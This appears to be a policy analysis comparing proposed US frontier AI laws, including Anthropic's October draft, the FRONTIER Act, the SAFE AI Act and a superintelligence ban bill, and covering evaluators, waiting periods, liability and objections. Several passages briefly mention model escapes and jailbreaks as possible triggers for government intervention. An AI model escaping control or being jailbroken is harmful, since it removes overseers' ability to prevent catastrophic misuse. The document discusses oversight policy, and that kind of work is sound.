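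Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act both require an evaluator that finds an imminent risk to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Under Anthropic's draft, the department could not stop the model even if it agreed with the evaluator, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Government lawyers would have to persuade a judge that a disaster was imminent even though no attacker had appeared. An estimate of that risk might be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, and that uncertainty would help the company.

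Anthropic had a recent reason to want a judge involved. US export controls halted access to two of its models on 12 June, and the government lifted them on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act also makes its procedure exclusive, but only for orders based on imminent catastrophic risk, so it may not affect export controls.

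### Routine duties under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would also regulate developers outside emergencies. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish a safety framework, comply with it and pay for a yearly audit of its compliance. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and $10 billion of such spending, must also hire a licensed evaluator. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that only this evaluator judges whether the developer's precautions are adequate.

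SB 53 also requires companies to comply with frameworks they write themselves, but two changes would make that duty stronger. A Commerce official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could include measurable targets, and each day of a violation would count as a separate violation. A company that promised a filter blocking 95% of dangerous requests but ran one blocking 90% could owe up to $90 million after 90 days.

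The evaluator's standard is looser. Precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model brings benefits of $50 billion a year and has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is

1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion per year.

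If the evaluator only compares the two amounts, the model passes even if a cheap safeguard could halve the risk. The British ALARP test would normally require that safeguard.

The evaluator reports to the government and the developer at least every six months, and must identify deficiencies and recommend corrective action. It must lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives the evaluator a strong reason to look for danger, but it may also recommend so many fixes that the important ones are overlooked. The bill requires officials to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but doesn't make clear whether those rules bind the developer, the evaluator or both.

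### What changed in Anthropic's position

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models that posed unacceptable risk. He cited aircraft inspection as a precedent, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The October draft was narrower, requiring a judge's order and an imminent catastrophe. A spokesperson said the draft represented the June proposals, which is hard to reconcile with those requirements.

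On 30 November, Amodei published five principles for legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) both summarise them:

1. Developers assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and the government can block those with unacceptable risks.
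3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
4. Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones.
5. The government can block training or use if a model's capabilities pass set thresholds and its safeguards have not kept up.

The comparison is inexact because the new proposal is an outline and the old one was a draft bill, but they differ on several important points.

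| | October draft | November principles |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| On what ground | Imminent danger of a catastrophe | Unacceptable risk, or safeguards that lag behind capabilities |
| State laws on the same subjects | Federal law would override some of them | States could be stricter than federal law |

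In the biological weapons case, officials could probably block the model under the November principles without showing that an attack was imminent. The developer still would not need permission for every model, because it could proceed unless someone blocked it. The fifth principle comes closest to making the developer prove safety, since a company that crosses a threshold would in practice have to show that its safeguards had kept up.

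The waiting period, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to prove anything. A developer that finishes a new model every six months could use each one to help build its successor for only about three months. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), regulators could extend the wait, which Amodei compares to a control rod in a reactor. Anthropic itself is trying a wait of only 14 days. A fixed delay is easy to enforce and gives evaluators time to find problems, but it delays harmless models as long as dangerous ones.

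The election may partly explain the change. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. According to Politico, Democrats had resisted attempts to override state AI laws, so the October draft might have had difficulty passing in the new Congress. Amodei may also have become more worried.

### The November plans in the House

Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only less strict state laws and would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

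On 19 November, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". It promises due process but does not describe how appeals would work.

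Maloy says companies should be able to show that they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. That could mean submitting a safety case, passing an outside check or obtaining approval. The emergency power depends on danger, so it seems that under the plan developers would have to provide evidence before wide use, but the government would have to justify a halt.

### OpenAI's changing position

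According to CSIS, OpenAI openly supported licensing powerful frontier models in 2023. By June 2026 it favoured a much weaker policy. Its blueprint for federal policy would have strengthened the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, without letting it block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the blueprint for listing obligations that depend on unstated prerequisites. For example, letting a developer release its model after a deadline protects the public only if the government has enough staff and good enough tests to finish testing by then.

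OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, according to Reuters. But mandatory rules need not give the government a veto.

OpenAI's leaders proposed common standards hours after Amodei's November essay. These standards go further, because a developer would have to prove that its safeguards are adequate at each capability threshold. But the proposal does not specify what governments would do, so it is unclear who would judge the evidence or stop a company that failed to meet the standards.

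InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and on other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' perplexity scores are hard to compare and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at planning an attack without reaching the next threshold. Outsiders also cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its own code. If passing a threshold triggers the duty to prove safety, someone other than the developer must be able to measure whether a model has passed it.

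### Permission first

A few members of Congress want the government to approve models in advance. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently prohibit systems that outperform people across most intellectual tasks, or that could destroy humanity or take away human control. It would also create a federal department. Companies would need the department's permission to develop or distribute qualifying advanced models, and a further approval before deploying them. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison for certain people who recklessly break the law.

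*Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the bill would pause systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until the department's review process was working. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is ten times that amount. In the biological weapons case, the company would have needed the department's approval before anyone could use the model. The reviewers might still have missed the weakness, but the department could then have ordered the company to modify or disconnect the model.

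Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, published in October, would license companies as well as approve models. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewable every ten years, and its executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. High-risk systems would also have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

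Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made a more moderate case for regulating companies in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They argued that the law should apply to large developers based on features of the business, such as spending on AI research, rather than to models based on computing power. A company's security, testing and internal use of AI affect all its models, and a computing power threshold can go out of date quickly. Regulating the company would also cover models it never releases.

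Their argument offers a good way to decide whom to regulate, but each model still needs to be examined, because a well-run company can build a dangerous one and a regulator can misjudge how well a company is run, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse. A rule based on spending could also miss a small company that adapts someone else's powerful model. The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. It defines a frontier model by computing power and uses company size to decide how much scrutiny the developer gets.

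### Liability when a company has complied

Amodei wants companies to remain liable under existing tort law, including negligence, for the harm they cause, even if they have followed the new safety rules. The FRONTIER Act similarly preserves generally applicable laws, which would normally include negligence.

Suppose a company passes every required test, but its managers ignore an engineer's warning about a jailbreak the tests do not cover, and someone later uses the jailbreak to injure people. The victims would lose their case if compliance were a complete defence, but they could rely on the engineer's warning if compliance were only evidence of care. Treating compliance as evidence is better while official tests are immature, because a company will often know about dangers that the regulator has not thought of.

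Companies can reasonably complain that they might spend a great deal on compliance and still face a jury. A legislature could reduce the disincentive to candour that Ramakrishnan describes by protecting candid reports from use in court, but this would put injured people who need the information at some disadvantage.

Liability can't replace the power to stop a model. A claim normally follows an injury, and a large enough disaster could cost more than the company is worth. Executives who expect that the company couldn't pay for such a disaster have less reason to prevent it than to prevent smaller harms.

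### The main objections

HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that Amodei's rules would rely on auditors with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. It gives no evidence that evaluators would favour the company, but the conflict of interest is a concern in a small field. The FRONTIER Act would make evaluators demonstrate independence from the industry, and Congress's audit office would report on it every year.

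Regulation can also protect large companies because they can afford to comply. The bills reduce this danger by exempting smaller firms from the heaviest duties. A waiting period might even hurt the leading company more than its rivals, since they could catch up while it waited. However, the exemptions could leave dangerous models outside the law if training becomes more efficient, because the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them.

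Officials will be blamed if they approve a model that kills people, but few people will notice the benefits lost if they refuse a safe one. They may therefore refuse too often. They may also use a vague test such as "unacceptable risk" against a company the government dislikes. The FRONTIER Act sensibly requires the Secretary to justify each order, makes orders expire, and gives Congress a copy. These safeguards suit emergency orders better than advance approval. If a company needs permission to start, a slow regulator can stop it by doing nothing, so an approval law would need deadlines for decisions as well as a right of appeal.

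Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed incident has caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The threshold for intervention in Anthropic's October draft can be met before such a disaster happens, because it concerns future danger. But officials would have to connect a harmless escape or a successful jailbreak to an imminent catastrophe. They may not have that evidence until shortly before the catastrophe, or after it, so they may intervene too late.

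Some harm is irreversible. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), people can copy them, and no order will retrieve every copy. Advance approval is therefore much more valuable for such a model than for one the developer can switch off on its own servers, and a law could treat the two differently.

Casar argues that AI too powerful for humans to control should be illegal, and that slowing down is not enough. Amodei replies that stopping development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and people would lose large benefits. The Sanders and Casar bill calls for international agreements to address the concern about authoritarian states, but these agreements would have to be verifiable and include China.

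The two sides also disagree about whether careful engineering can make such systems safe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts this without arguing for it. Good practice has reduced some risks from current models, but that is weak evidence about systems far more capable than their developers. If Amodei is wrong, no safety case for such a system would be sound, and a ban would be safer than asking officials to review safety cases. Someone would still have to decide which systems the ban covered, and developers would have a strong incentive to argue that their models fell just below the threshold.
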